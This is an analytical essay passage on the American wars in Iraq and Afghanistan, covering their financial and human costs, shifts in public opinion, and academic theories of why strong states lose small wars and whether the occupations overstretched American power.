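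Other interviewees blamed the invasion of Iraq, which drew special forces, drones and the best trainers away from Afghanistan while it was still quiet. Kate Clark, who investigated the Takhar air strike, doubts that more Americans would have helped, because the ones already there were backing the wrong people. She is probably right about soldiers, but more trainers could have helped, since rotating units of the part-time National Guard took over building the Afghan army after 2003.

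Accounts differ on how much the American withdrawal explains the collapse in Afghanistan. In its 2022 interim report, SIGAR called the decision to leave the single most important factor in the army's collapse, VOA reported at the time. Hugo Llorens, who ran the American embassy in Kabul in 2016 and 2017, thinks a small force could have stayed at an affordable cost. Michael McKinley, the ambassador before him, says he and others were already discussing a possible collapse five years before it happened. Both could be right. A few thousand troops and plenty of air strikes might have kept the Taliban out of Kabul for years, but the government showed no sign of becoming able to do without them. The Afghanistan War Commission's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists documents on the surge and the withdrawal that the commission has yet to see, and the commission's final findings are due in August 2027.

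The Soviet Union's experience suggests that the republic need not have fallen in ten days. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and most observers expected the communist president, Mohammad Najibullah, to fall within months. He used money and weapons from Moscow to buy the loyalty of militia leaders, including Abdul Rashid Dostum, whom Ghani later tried to sideline. Najibullah stayed in power for three years. Then the Soviet Union broke up and the aid stopped. Dostum changed sides, and the government collapsed in April 1992.

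## What did the wars cost, and why did the stronger side give up first?

The Soviet Union kept paying its Afghan partner until it broke up. The United States had suffered no such collapse by 2021, but it still gave up before the Taliban did. In twenty years the Taliban and their allies had lost perhaps 50,000 fighters, about twenty times as many as the American military lost in Afghanistan.

### What the $8 trillion covers

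The best-known estimate of the financial cost comes from the Costs of War Project, a research group at Brown University. In *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026), the project estimates that the federal government spent or committed itself to spend more than $8 trillion. The total covers much more than Afghanistan and Iraq, including operations in places such as Somalia and counterterrorism inside the United States. The table uses the breakdown in the project's *U.S. Federal Budget* and The Intercept's figure for what the government had already paid for veterans' care.

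| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| War operations, including foreign aid | $2.3 trillion |
| Increases in the Pentagon's ordinary budget that the project blames on the wars | $0.9 trillion |
| Homeland security | $1.1 trillion |
| Interest on money borrowed for the wars | $1.1 trillion |
| Veterans' care already paid for by 2022 | $0.5 trillion |
| Veterans' care still to come, up to 2050 | $2.2 trillion |

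The two lines for veterans probably overlap. The Watson Institute, which housed the project at Brown, puts the cost of veterans' care from 2001 to 2050 at $2.2 trillion to $2.5 trillion, and that period includes the years already paid for. Counting those years only once would lower the total to between $7.6 trillion and $7.9 trillion.

About $2.3 trillion of the money already spent went on Afghanistan and Pakistan, and $2.1 trillion on Iraq and Syria. (The $2.3 trillion for operations is a separate figure that happens to be the same.) Most of the future cost of veterans' care also comes from these two wars, so the occupations and their aftermath account for more than $6 trillion of the $8 trillion. Splitting shared costs between wars involves a good deal of guesswork. The project's 2023 estimate for Iraq and Syria was only $1.79 trillion, even though it covered more years than the earlier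 one.

Official figures are much lower. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service put the cost of all the wars at $1.6 trillion, according to Financial Advisor's *Wars Have Cost the U.S. $1.6 Trillion Since 9/11*. The same year, Neta Crawford, a founder of the Brown project, estimated $4.4 trillion. The official report left out lifetime care for veterans, interest, and increases in the ordinary defence budget. Amy Belasco, who wrote it, objected that such costs were hard to compute and that the methods might not be appropriate. For Afghanistan alone, the Pentagon put its war costs at about $825 billion by the end of 2020, little more than a third of the Brown figure.

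Belasco's objection has some force, particularly on interest. If the Treasury borrows $100 at 4 per cent and repays it after ten years, it pays $140 in all. But taxpayers keep the $100 in the meantime and can earn a return on it, so economists would normally put the cost at $100. Without interest, the Afghan war costs about $1.8 trillion instead of $2.3 trillion. Counting the increases in the Pentagon's budget as a cost of the wars is also doubtful, because nobody knows what Congress would have given it without them.

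Veterans' care is different because the government owes it by law and would not owe it if the veterans had not gone to war. Operations and veterans' care together cost between $4.5 trillion and $4.8 trillion, mostly for the two occupations. This seems the most defensible figure, though it leaves out what allies spent. Relative to their ordinary military budgets, Britain and Canada each spent about half as much on Afghanistan as the United States did.

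All of these totals are far above what American officials predicted. In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's chief economic adviser, put the upper bound for Iraq at $100 billion to $200 billion. Mitch Daniels, the budget director, later estimated $50 billion to $60 billion. By 2014 even the narrow official count for Iraq had reached about $815 billion, at least thirteen times Daniels's estimate.

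### Paying later

The United States paid for earlier wars partly by raising taxes. President Truman raised them twice in the first years of the Korean War, and in 1968, during the Vietnam War, Congress added a 10 per cent surcharge to income tax. President Bush cut taxes in 2001 and again in 2003, two months after the invasion of Iraq. The Watson Institute describes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan as funded entirely through debt, which is fair given that the government ran a deficit every year from 2002.

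Borrowing moved the cost to people who had no say in the wars. The project expects interest payments to pass $2 trillion by 2030, about as much as the operations themselves cost. Veterans' care is another deferred cost, because it peaks decades after a war, when the veterans are old. Bilmes (2021) notes in *The Long-Term Costs of United States Care for Veterans* that spending on this care rose from 2.4 per cent of the federal budget in 2001 to 4.9 per cent in 2020, even though the number of living veterans fell from 25.3 million to 18.5 million.

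Borrowing also made the wars easier to support. In survey experiments in the United States and Britain, Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps found that people were less willing to back a war when they read that the government would pay for it with taxes rather than borrowing, whichever party they supported (*Borrowing Support for War*, 2017). The experiments described an imaginary war, so they can't show how much difference a tax would have made in 2006. Still, voters couldn't see the cost of the wars on their tax returns, so those who opposed the wars for that reason had to look at the national debt.

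### The dead and the wounded

The figures below cover deaths from the fighting itself and American soldiers' deaths from accidents or illness. Most come from the 2021 edition of *Human Cost of Post-9/11 Wars*, by Crawford and Catherine Lutz. The American military figure for Afghanistan comes from the A-Mark Foundation, which took it from the Pentagon's casualty records.

| Who died | Afghanistan, 2001–2021 | Iraq, 2003–2021 |
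| --- | --- | --- |
| American military | 2,456 | about 4,600 |
| Contractors working for the United States | about 3,900 | about 3,650 |
| Other coalition troops | about 1,140 | about 320 |
| Local soldiers and police | 66,000–69,000 | 46,000–49,000 |
| Insurgents | about 53,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Civilians | about 46,000 | 186,000–209,000 |
| Total | about 176,000 | 275,000–306,000 |

The Costs of War Project's *U.S. Military, Veterans, Contractors & Allies* estimates that 8,189 contractors died in all the post-9/11 wars, compared with at least 7,053 American soldiers. The contractor figure is an estimate because many of the dead were foreigners whose employers never reported their deaths.

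Body armour and quick surgery made American soldiers much more likely to survive their wounds than in earlier wars. By February 2013 the military had counted 50,444 surviving casualties of the two wars, according to a paper by Zoë Wool in the Costs of War Project's *Economic* collection. Many others came home with injuries that were not apparent at the time. More than 40 per cent of post-9/11 veterans are entitled to disability payments for life, compared with fewer than 25 per cent of veterans of the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam and the first Gulf War. Part of the gap is due to broader rules on who qualifies.

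The project also says that at least four times as many service members and veterans of these wars have died by suicide as in combat. The wars very likely caused some of these suicides, because the military's suicide rate had been low by historical standards and rose sharply after 2004. But the comparison can mislead, because some people in any group of several million would have died by suicide over twenty years even without a war.

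The number of Iraqi dead is much less certain than the table suggests. Its civilian figures rest largely on deaths recorded by reporters, hospitals or officials, so they miss people whose families buried them without telling anyone. Household surveys avoid this problem but have produced very different estimates. A survey published in *The Lancet* in 2006 estimated 601,000 violent deaths by July 2006, while a larger one by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization estimated 151,000 by June 2006. The lower figure is more credible because the larger survey covered far more neighbourhoods, and because an American association of pollsters censured the leader of the *Lancet* study for refusing to disclose basic details of his methods. The lower figure is still about three times the count from press reports for the same period.

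Reports sometimes give higher totals because they cover a wider area. Army Times' *Wars in Iraq and Syria cost half a million lives, nearly $3T* (2023) attributes more than 550,000 deaths to the Iraq war, but that number includes deaths in Syria, where most of the killing was between Syrians. For all the post-9/11 wars, the project counts 905,000 to 940,000 direct deaths, including at least 408,000 civilians.

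Wars also kill people by destroying clinics, water supplies and livelihoods. The project estimates 3.6 million to 3.8 million of these indirect deaths. Nobody counted them, so Stephanie Savell's *How Death Outlives War* (2023) multiplied direct deaths by four, a ratio that an earlier study of other conflicts had suggested as a cautious average. The true ratio varies enormously from war to war. In Afghanistan, the UN estimates that the death rate of children under five fell by roughly half between 2000 and 2020, because the foreigners fighting the Taliban were also paying for clinics. More children might have lived without the fighting, but it is not clear that indirect deaths rose compared with the Taliban's rule in 2000. Iraq had a working health system to lose, so the estimate is more plausible there.

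The Costs of War Project's *Findings* adds that the wars displaced 38 million people in eight countries. Almost all of the people killed or displaced could not vote in American elections.

### How Americans turned against the wars

Gallup, the polling company, regularly asked Americans whether sending troops to each country had been a mistake.

| War | Date | Called it a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
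| Iraq | March 2003 | 23% |
| Iraq | June 2004 | 54% |
| Iraq | April 2008 | 63% |
| Afghanistan | November 2001 | 9% |
| Afghanistan | February 2014 | 49% |
| Afghanistan | August 2021 | 47% |

A majority of Americans had turned against the Iraq war after fifteen months, and opposition in 2008 was slightly above Gallup's highest reading for Vietnam. A clear majority never opposed the Afghan war. Americans saw it as a response to the attacks of 2001, and for years it was also the smaller war.

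Voters were slow to punish Bush for Iraq. He won re-election in November 2004, when the country was about evenly divided over the war. David Karol and Edward Miguel's *The Electoral Cost of War* (2007) compared states with more and fewer casualties, and estimated that he would have won almost two percentage points more of the vote without any casualties. In November 2006 the Democrats took both houses of Congress. Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found that Republican Senate candidates' share of the vote fell more in places that had lost more soldiers.

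That election was the clearest vote against the war, but it led to more troops in Iraq. Bush dismissed Rumsfeld the next day and announced the surge two months later. In 2007 the new Congress passed a bill with a timetable for withdrawal, which Bush vetoed. Congress then funded the war without a timetable, since few members wanted to be accused of abandoning soldiers in the field.

Iraq mattered more in the 2008 Democratic primaries, in which Barack Obama had opposed the invasion and Hillary Clinton had voted to authorise it, than in the general election, by which time the financial crisis had overshadowed it. In exit polls 63 per cent of voters named the economy as the most important issue and 10 per cent named Iraq. Bush agreed in November 2008 to withdraw by the end of 2011, largely because the Iraqi government insisted on a deadline. Obama later discussed leaving a few thousand soldiers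 behind, but Iraqi politicians would not give them immunity from Iraqi courts. In a Gallup poll in autumn 2011, 75 per cent of Americans approved of the withdrawal, but the decision had also depended on Iraqi politicians.

Withdrawal from Afghanistan was popular under both Trump and Biden. In August 2020, six months after the Trump administration signed the Doha agreement, 76 per cent of Americans wanted to bring the troops home, according to a YouGov poll for the Charles Koch Institute, which campaigned for withdrawal. In July 2021, a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey found 70 per cent in favour of Biden's plan, including 56 per cent of Republicans. Support dropped once people saw the consequences. Morning Consult measured it at 69 per cent in April 2021 and 49 per cent in mid-August, as Kabul fell.

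### Unequal stakes

The classic explanation for outcomes like these is Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, published in 1975 as the war in Vietnam was ending. Mack argued that because the insurgents cannot invade the big nation, its people are not fighting for their survival, and the war competes with everything else they want from their government. The insurgents see foreign troops in their own towns, so for them the war comes first. They don't have to beat the foreign army, only to survive and keep inflicting losses until politicians in the big nation begin to quarrel over whether the war is worth it.

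On this account, the big nation's strength weakens its resolve. The Taliban could not threaten the existence of the United States, so the United States could accept losing to them. The casualties are consistent with this, since the Afghan insurgents kept fighting even though they lost roughly two hundred times as many people, relative to population, as the American military did.

Saying that the Taliban won because they cared more is circular if the only evidence that they cared more is that they outlasted the Americans. Mack avoids this by looking at which side could invade the other, which anyone can check before a war starts. But big nations have always been safe from invasion by small, distant ones, and they have still won most of their small wars. Unequal stakes also don't explain why the Afghan army on the American side collapsed, since its soldiers had as much to lose as the Taliban.

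Gil Merom argued in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that a strong army can usually crush an insurgency if it is brutal enough, but that educated citizens in a democracy will not tolerate the brutality or heavy losses among their own soldiers. A government that reduces one makes the other worse, because sparing civilians usually puts soldiers at greater risk. His cases are France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. The French army had largely defeated the rebels inside Algeria by 1960, but France left two years later, after a bitter argument at home over torture and conscription.

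Neither of the later wars fits this explanation very well. The photographs of American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, published in April 2004, badly damaged the American cause, but the debate at home was mostly about American deaths and whether the war was working. Dictatorships lose such wars too. Soviet forces killed Afghan civilians on an enormous scale in the 1980s, with no free press to criticize them, and still withdrew. Jason Lyall tested the general claim in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010) and found that democracies were no more likely than other states to lose to insurgents or to fight them for longer.

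Ivan Arreguín-Toft thought that strategy mattered more than stakes. His *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examined about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. The strong side won about 71 per cent of them, but the weak side's share of victories rose steadily, from 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 per cent after 1950. He argued that Mack's theory cannot explain this change, since the stakes were as unequal in 1820 as in 1970.

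Arreguín-Toft divided strategies into direct ones, which target the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which target the enemy's will to fight. Indirect strategies include guerrilla warfare and what he calls barbarism, the deliberate killing of civilians. If both sides choose the same type, the strong side's greater resources should decide the war quickly. If the strong side attacks directly and the weak side refuses battle, the war drags on. In his data, the strong side won 77 per cent of wars when the strategies matched, and the weak side won 64 per cent when they differed.

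The Taliban's history fits this pattern closely. They lost in 2001, when they tried to hold front lines against American bombers, and won after they came back as guerrillas. But a mismatch of strategies hurts the stronger side mainly by prolonging the war, which would not matter to a government willing to fight for ever. Arreguín-Toft accepts that long wars create political trouble at home, so his theory needs something like Mack's to complete it. The data are also of little use in judging the method the Americans turned to in 2007, because protecting civilians and hiring former insurgents is neither a direct attack on an army nor barbarism.

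Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) uses a strong state's aims to predict which small wars it will lose. A state goes to war when it thinks the goal is worth the lives and money it expects to lose, and it leaves if the losses turn out to be more than the goal is worth. It can estimate fairly well what it will take to seize territory or remove a regime, because that depends mostly on its own strength. What it will take to make people change their behaviour is harder to estimate, because that depends on how much they will endure, which the state can't observe in advance. In 122 wars and interventions since 1945, strong states were more likely to fail the more their aims depended on the other side's compliance. This matches the record of aims in Iraq and Afghanistan, and it helps explain why Daniels was so wrong about the cost.

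### Do casualties or failure turn the public?

John Mueller studied polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars and found that support fell in a regular way as casualties rose. It fell by about 15 percentage points each time the total number of casualties grew tenfold:

support = *a* − 15 × log₁₀(casualties),

where *a* depends on the war. The first losses therefore do the most damage. Going from 100 casualties to 1,000 costs a government as much support as going from 1,000 to 10,000, because those who give up easily have already done so. In *The Iraq Syndrome* (2005), Mueller argued that Iraq was following the same course, but at a much lower price. By early 2005 about half of Americans called it a mistake, with some 1,500 dead. In Vietnam it had taken nearly 20,000 deaths to reach that point. His explanation was that Americans thought less was at stake.

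Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler disagreed in *Success Matters* (2005). They asked Americans how many more deaths they would accept in Iraq, whether the invasion had been right, and whether the United States would succeed. People's views on the invasion and on the chance of success both affected how many deaths they would accept, but expecting success mattered more. On this view, the public will accept heavy losses in a war it expects to win, and deaths reduce support mainly when they look like a sign of failure.

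Feaver had a chance to apply the idea when he joined the National Security Council staff in 2005. He helped write the *National Strategy for Victory in Iraq*, which Bush presented that November in a speech that used the word "victory" fifteen times. Support for the war did not recover. This doesn't refute the theory, because the bombing at Samarra came three months later and people had good reason to doubt the speech.

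Critics also pointed out that supporting a war may lead people to expect success, rather than the reverse, since someone who supports a war, perhaps because his party does, will tend to tell a pollster that it will succeed. Adam Berinsky found that many Americans did not know how many soldiers had died in Iraq, and that telling them the right number did not change their opinion of the war. He concluded that most people take their view from politicians they trust. Republicans and Democrats did react to the war very differently, which is hard to explain by casualties or events in Iraq, since both parties' voters read about the same ones.

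The surge is a useful test because conditions improved while the cumulative death toll kept rising. Between February 2007 and February 2008, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that the war was going well rose from 30 per cent to 48 per cent. The share who thought the invasion had been right stayed at about 40 per cent or just below. Demands to bring the troops home eased slightly. Good news therefore seems to have made people somewhat more patient with a war they had already decided was a mistake, as Gelpi and his colleagues would expect, but not nearly patient enough for a government to fight on for another decade.

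Neither theory explains the end in Afghanistan, because the United States gave up when fewer Americans were dying there than at almost any time since 2001. American deaths peaked at about 500 in 2010 and fell to around 20 a year or fewer from 2015. Between February 2020 and the bombing at Kabul airport in August 2021, the Taliban and other groups killed no American soldiers in combat.

### Why did it take twenty years?

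Most Americans hardly felt the costs of the wars, which helps explain why they did not end them sooner. The United States had abolished conscription in 1973, so only volunteers went. Between 1.9 million and 3 million people served in the post-9/11 wars, out of a population of more than 300 million. Over half of them went more than once, which meant that fewer families had anyone at risk. In *The Casualty Gap* (2010), Kriner and Shen showed that the dead came disproportionately from poorer and less educated communities, which have less influence in Washington.

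There is good evidence that conscription changes people's views of a war. In December 1969 the American government drew birthdays at random to decide which young men to call up first for Vietnam. *Caught in the Draft* (2011), by Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, compared men whose birthdays were drawn early with men whose birthdays were drawn late. Those drawn early became more opposed to the war, and some of the difference was still there decades later. Since chance alone separated the two groups, the risk of having to go must have caused the difference. In Iraq and Afghanistan, contractors reduced the visible burden of the wars, because the Pentagon left them out of the troop numbers and deaths it announced. Machines that replaced soldiers would reduce that burden much further.

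Fighting with volunteers and borrowed money explains why there was so little pressure to leave and so little enthusiasm for staying. By 2020, the three main American television networks gave Afghanistan about five minutes of evening news in the whole year. When voters ignore a war, it can go on for a long time, but they also don't resist a president who wants to end it.

Presidents had their own reason to continue the war. Suppose, in made-up units, that a president loses 1 in money, lives and popularity for each further year in Afghanistan, and 10 if Kabul falls while he is in office. A president with four years to serve loses 4 by staying and 10 by leaving, so he stays and hands the war to his successor, who faces the same choice. After five terms, the country has lost 20 to avoid losing 10. Bush, Obama and Trump served five terms between them, which cover roughly the twenty years of the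 war. Trump had called for withdrawal since before he ran for office, but in August 2017 he sent more troops, saying that his original instinct had been to pull out.

By 2021 the case for leaving had grown stronger. The Taliban had stopped attacking Americans because of the Doha agreement, and would probably have started again if Biden had stayed past the deadline, making another year more dangerous for Americans than the last. Trump had signed the agreement, so he would share the blame for leaving. The fall of Kabul still hurt Biden. In a *Washington Post*-ABC News poll at the end of August, 77 per cent of Americans supported the withdrawal, but 60 per cent disapproved of how he had handled it. His Gallup approval rating fell from 49 per cent in August to 43 per cent in September, although Covid-19 was spreading again that month too.

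## Did the occupations overstretch American power?

The fall of Kabul revived an old argument that the United States had taken on more commitments than it could afford. The best-known version is in the historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers five centuries. In Kennedy's account, a state whose economy grows faster than its neighbours' acquires trade, territory and allies abroad, then needs a bigger army and navy to protect them. Some of the money for these forces comes out of investment that would have kept the economy growing, so rivals that spend less on their militaries catch up. Eventually the state still has the commitments it had at its peak, but a smaller share of the world's output to defend them with.

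Kennedy called this condition imperial overstretch. In a passage quoted in Automatic Ballpoint's *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, he warned that the United States ran the same risk because it had inherited a vast array of commitments made decades earlier. He meant relative decline, in which a country can grow richer every year and still lose power because others grow faster. A New Statesman retrospective on Kennedy's book (2023) illustrates this with Lenin's remark in 1918 that Germany had been economically insignificant beside England half a century earlier.

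Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, had made a similar argument in the chapter "Equilibrium and Decline" of *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He wrote that once a dominant state has expanded as far as it profitably can, the cost of maintaining its position tends to rise faster than its ability to pay. Weapons become more expensive, growth slows as the country gets rich, and its citizens want to consume more. For example, if the cost rises by 4 per cent a year and the economy grows by 2 per cent, a burden of 5 per cent of output becomes 10 per cent after about 36 years.

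People who say that Iraq and Afghanistan overstretched the United States may be making different claims, which need separate evidence. One is that the country ran out of money, as Kennedy's theory would suggest. Another is that it had too few soldiers and too little attention left for the rest of the world. A third is that Americans lost the willingness to intervene abroad.

### The wars as a share of the economy

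Combined spending on the two wars peaked, as a share of the economy, in the 2008 fiscal year. The Pentagon received a little under $180 billion for them, or 1.2 per cent of American output of about $14.4 trillion. All defence spending that year came to about $616 billion, or 4.3 per cent of output.

The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) gives the same two shares for earlier wars. The last column below is the total share minus the war share.

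| War | Peak year | War spending, % of output | All defence, % of output | Defence without the war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korea | 1952 | 4.2 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Vietnam | 1968 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Iraq, Afghanistan and related operations | 2008 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

In 2008, all American military spending, including the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, was a smaller share of output than military spending outside the Vietnam War had been in 1968. Even in 1962, before the large deployments to Vietnam, defence spending was 9.3 per cent of output, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

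These figures leave out veterans' care and interest, but they do so for all three wars. The Congressional Research Service thinks the recent figures use a broader definition of war spending than the Vietnam ones, which would make the recent wars look more expensive. A harsher test is to charge the Costs of War Project's full $8 trillion to the years from 2001 to 2021. American output over those years was roughly $340 trillion, so the share is still only about 2.4 per cent.

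The interest rate on ten-year US government debt fell from about 5 per cent in 2001 to about 1.5 per cent in 2021, whereas a government that is running out of money has to pay more to borrow. The Federal Reserve was, however, holding rates down by 2021. Federal debt held by the public grew by about $19 trillion over the same period. War operations and the veterans' care already paid for account for perhaps a seventh of that increase, while tax cuts, the recession after 2008 and the pandemic account for much more.

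### Did the spending slow American growth?

Kennedy's argument also requires military spending to reduce growth. Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth, political scientists who defend America's alliances and overseas bases, looked for evidence of this in *Don't Come Home, America* (2012). They found no agreed theory or accepted result in economics showing that lower military spending would make the American economy grow faster. They cite a review which concluded that research had not found military spending to be a significant determinant of growth. Karen Rasler and William Thompson tested the claim on leading powers and did not find that a trade-off between consumption and investment was critical to those powers' relative decline.

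Japan and West Germany stopped catching up with the United States after the 1980s, although the overstretch argument implies that allies should also have gained from letting America pay for their defence. Their earlier gains had made this seem plausible, but they stopped catching up at about the point where ordinary growth theory would expect rich countries to slow down. Over the next twenty years, the United States held or improved its position while spending much more on its military than they did.

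Brooks and colleagues accept that spending at Soviet levels, 20 to 25 per cent of output for decades, would probably do harm. Studies comparing dozens of countries might not detect smaller effects. If the government had instead put 1.2 per cent of output every year into roads, schools and research that returned 8 per cent a year, output would have been about 0.1 per cent higher after one year and about 1 per cent higher after ten. By 2011 that would have been worth more than $150 billion a year, a serious loss that such studies would be unlikely to find.

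But it would hardly have changed America's rank. China's economy grew from about 13 per cent of America's in 2001 to about 48 per cent in 2011. If American output had been 1 per cent higher, the 2011 figure would have been half a percentage point lower. Kennedy was right that uneven growth changes which states are powerful, but the wars explain very little of the difference in growth between America and China.

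Kennedy's historical cases also differ from this one. Brooks and colleagues point out that the great powers in his book overextended themselves because other great powers were arming against them. No great power was arming against the United States on a comparable scale in 2003. Kennedy had noticed the difference himself. In February 2002, after the first victory in Afghanistan, he wrote in the *Financial Times* that "being the world's single superpower on the cheap is astonishing".

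### An army with nothing in reserve

The claim that the wars used up American soldiers is much stronger. *Command of the Commons* (Posen, 2003) reports that in June 2003, before most Americans realised that an insurgency had begun, an army officer said he had not seen the army so stretched in his 31 years of service. Only the summer before, the Pentagon had considered cutting 90,000 uniformed personnel, largely because soldiers had become so expensive.

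In late 2006 General Peter Schoomaker, the army's chief of staff, publicly warned a commission appointed by Congress that "we will break the active component" if the army could not call on reservists repeatedly. In early 2007 General Peter Pace, the chairman of the joint chiefs, officially rated the risk that the military could not respond fully to another crisis as significant, up from moderate.

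Quinlivan's formula for rotation shows how little was left. During the surge, soldiers served 15 months abroad and could expect about 12 months at home. Setting *T* to 15 and solving for *f*,

12 = 15 × (1/*f* − 1), so *f* = 0.56.

More than half of the units in the rotation were abroad at any time. The army's goal was two years at home for each year away, which would have put a third of them abroad. Most brigades at home were recovering or preparing to go back, so they had little time to train for any other kind of war.

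The army also had to accept recruits it would once have turned away. The share of its new soldiers who had finished high school fell from 92 per cent in 2004 to 79 per cent in 2007, when the number of waivers for felony convictions roughly doubled from the year before, to 511. The government decided in January 2007 to add 65,000 soldiers to the active army, but recruiting and training them took years.

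Afghanistan suffered most from the shortage of troops. In December 2007 Admiral Mike Mullen, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress, "In Afghanistan, we do what we can. In Iraq, we do what we must." It is harder to find a crisis elsewhere in which more troops would have changed what the United States did. When Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, the United States flew home about 2,000 Georgian soldiers who had been helping it in Iraq, but it would almost certainly not have fought Russia even with twice as many brigades to spare.

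The strain on recruiting was also temporary. Tours went back to twelve months in the second half of 2008, and by 2009 the army was again filling its ranks with high-school graduates, partly because the recession left them few other jobs. Diverting attention from Asia may have done more harm than the loss of readiness. Bush came to office in 2001 calling China a strategic competitor, but it was not until November 2011, a month before the last convoy left Iraq, that Barack Obama announced a shift in American focus to Asia.

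### Why command of the sea and air did not help on the ground

The navy and most of the air force had people and equipment to spare throughout. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, explains why they could not make up for the shortage of soldiers. He argues that the United States has command of the commons, meaning the sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet. By command he means that it gets far more military use out of these areas than anyone else and can credibly threaten to keep others out. Anyone who fought the United States for control of them would lose, and could not try again for a very long time.

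The cost of competing with the American military deters challengers. A nuclear attack submarine cost more than $1 billion when Posen was writing, and an aircraft carrier cost $5 billion. In 2001 the Pentagon budgeted nearly as much for research and development as France and Germany together spent on their armed forces. Command of the sea also gives the United States more reach than it gave nineteenth-century Britain, whose navy could not hit anything beyond the range of its guns. American satellites can find large targets far inland, and American aircraft can destroy them.

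American forces enter what Posen calls the contested zone when they operate close to the ground or within a few hundred kilometres of a hostile shore. Their opponents there usually have more at stake, as Mack had argued. These opponents have plenty of young men, know the terrain, and may have studied how Americans fight. Their weapons are also cheap. An AK-47 cost as little as $200 in Somalia, so the price of one aircraft carrier would have bought 25 million rifles.

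Operation Anaconda, in March 2002, is one of his examples. American and Afghan troops attacked fighters in the Shah-e-Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan after studying it with every kind of sensor they had, but they had probably located no more than half of the enemy's positions. Some helicopters landed almost on top of enemy positions. Seven Apache attack helicopters joined the battle on the first day, and four were too badly damaged to keep fighting.

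Cities are worse for an attacker. Posen cites a military rule of thumb that a company, usually 100 to 200 soldiers, needs a day to capture one well-defended city block and loses 30 to 40 per cent of its men. After two such fights it needs months to recover. The active army had about 180 infantry companies, so by this rule it could have taken about 360 blocks before it had to stop.

Command of the commons also gives the United States control over timing. It can blockade an enemy for years and attack when it chooses, as it did with Iraq between 1991 and 2003. An occupier gives up this advantage because the insurgents decide when to fight.

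Posen's account does not explain everything that went wrong. His concept of the contested zone is mainly about battles, and he expected the United States to win most of them but suffer painful losses. It did win most of them, but retaking Fallujah house by house in November 2004 did not help American troops identify which returning residents would plant bombs. Posen did recognise that the United States would face a policing problem if it tried to conquer and reorganise populous countries. He concluded that it had the power to protect allies and keep the peace between great powers, but not to remove every threat by itself.

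### The reluctance over Syria

An essay from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD (2020) argued that an "Afghanistan-Iraq syndrome" had replaced the Vietnam syndrome. The essay used the term for a belief across the political spectrum that pulling back would save money and make the United States safer.

Syria is the clearest case. In 2012 Obama said that the use of chemical weapons there would cross a red line. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count, and Obama prepared to bomb the Syrian army. The British prime minister, David Cameron, asked parliament to support military action. He told members that Iraq had poisoned "the well of public opinion", and lost the vote by 285 to 272. Obama then asked Congress for approval, and seemed likely to lose there too. Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead,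 and Obama agreed.

There were reasons besides Iraq. Obama doubted that a few days of bombing would achieve much, and some of the Syrian rebels were jihadists. But even when asking for air strikes that risked few American lives, against a government that had just gassed civilians, he had to promise on television that he would not start another Iraq or Afghanistan. It is hard to imagine him needing to make that promise without the two wars.

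American leaders remained willing to use force, but they avoided another war like those in Iraq and Afghanistan. The United States bombed Libya in 2011 and the Islamic State from 2014, struck a Syrian air base in 2017 and Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018, and went to war with Iran in 2026. Robert Gates, defence secretary under both Bush and Obama, told cadets at West Point in February 2011 that anyone who advised sending "a big American land army" to Asia, the Middle East or Africa should have his head examined. In Posen's terms, the United States went on fighting from the commons and kept most of its own soldiers out of the contested zone.

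Whether this reluctance to send ground troops counts as lost power depends on whether it is justified. *Pick Your Battles* (2014), an essay reposted by Strategic Study India, argues that the easy victory over Iraq in 1991 made American leaders overconfident, and that the later failures taught them never to send ground troops, though some threats may require it. That is a fair objection to an absolute rule, but a government that has twice failed to build a state under occupation has good reason to expect to fail a third time, so much of the reluctance looks sensible.

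### Were the wars affordable mistakes?

Brooks and Wohlforth think the wars did not seriously damage America's position. Their strategy of "deep engagement" consists of alliances in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East, and the bases and institutions that support them. It makes invasions like that of Iraq possible but does not require them. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *America the Strong*, they see Iraq as a major exception to a strategy that had been sound for sixty years.

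They also expected defence spending to fall below 3 per cent of output by 2017, once the wars had ended, but it fell only to about 3.1 per cent. They cite an estimate by Benjamin Friedman and Justin Logan, two critics of the strategy, that giving up all of America's alliances and bringing every soldier home would save about $900 billion over ten years. That is a little over half a per cent of output a year. The two wars cost about twice that share at their peak.

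Critics of American strategy have a better argument than its effect on the budget. As Brooks and his co-authors noted in Foreign Affairs, the case for pulling back rests mostly on other objections. One is that the United States could have done other things instead. The Quincy Institute's *The Price of Primacy* argues that it could have strengthened the laws and institutions that restrain war, and led on problems such as climate change. But nothing suggests that the Bush administration would have spent the money or the time on these if it had stayed out of Iraq. The war should be compared with what the administration would probably have done instead, which may have been a larger tax cut.

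It is easier to show that the occupations diverted the military from preparing for other wars. Gates complained in 2008 that the Pentagon suffered from "next-war-itis", preparing for future wars while soldiers were dying in the present ones. He bought thousands of mine-resistant trucks, which saved lives in Iraq but are of little use in the Pacific. In 2009 he stopped production of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, at 187 aircraft. China was then building missiles to keep American ships away from its coast. Posen had thought it plausible in 2003 that China would master such weapons within about a decade. Brooks and colleagues wrote in 2012 that China's rise would not require a dramatic increase in American military effort anytime soon. That judgement now looks much too relaxed. China would surely have armed without the occupations too, but the United States might have responded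 sooner.

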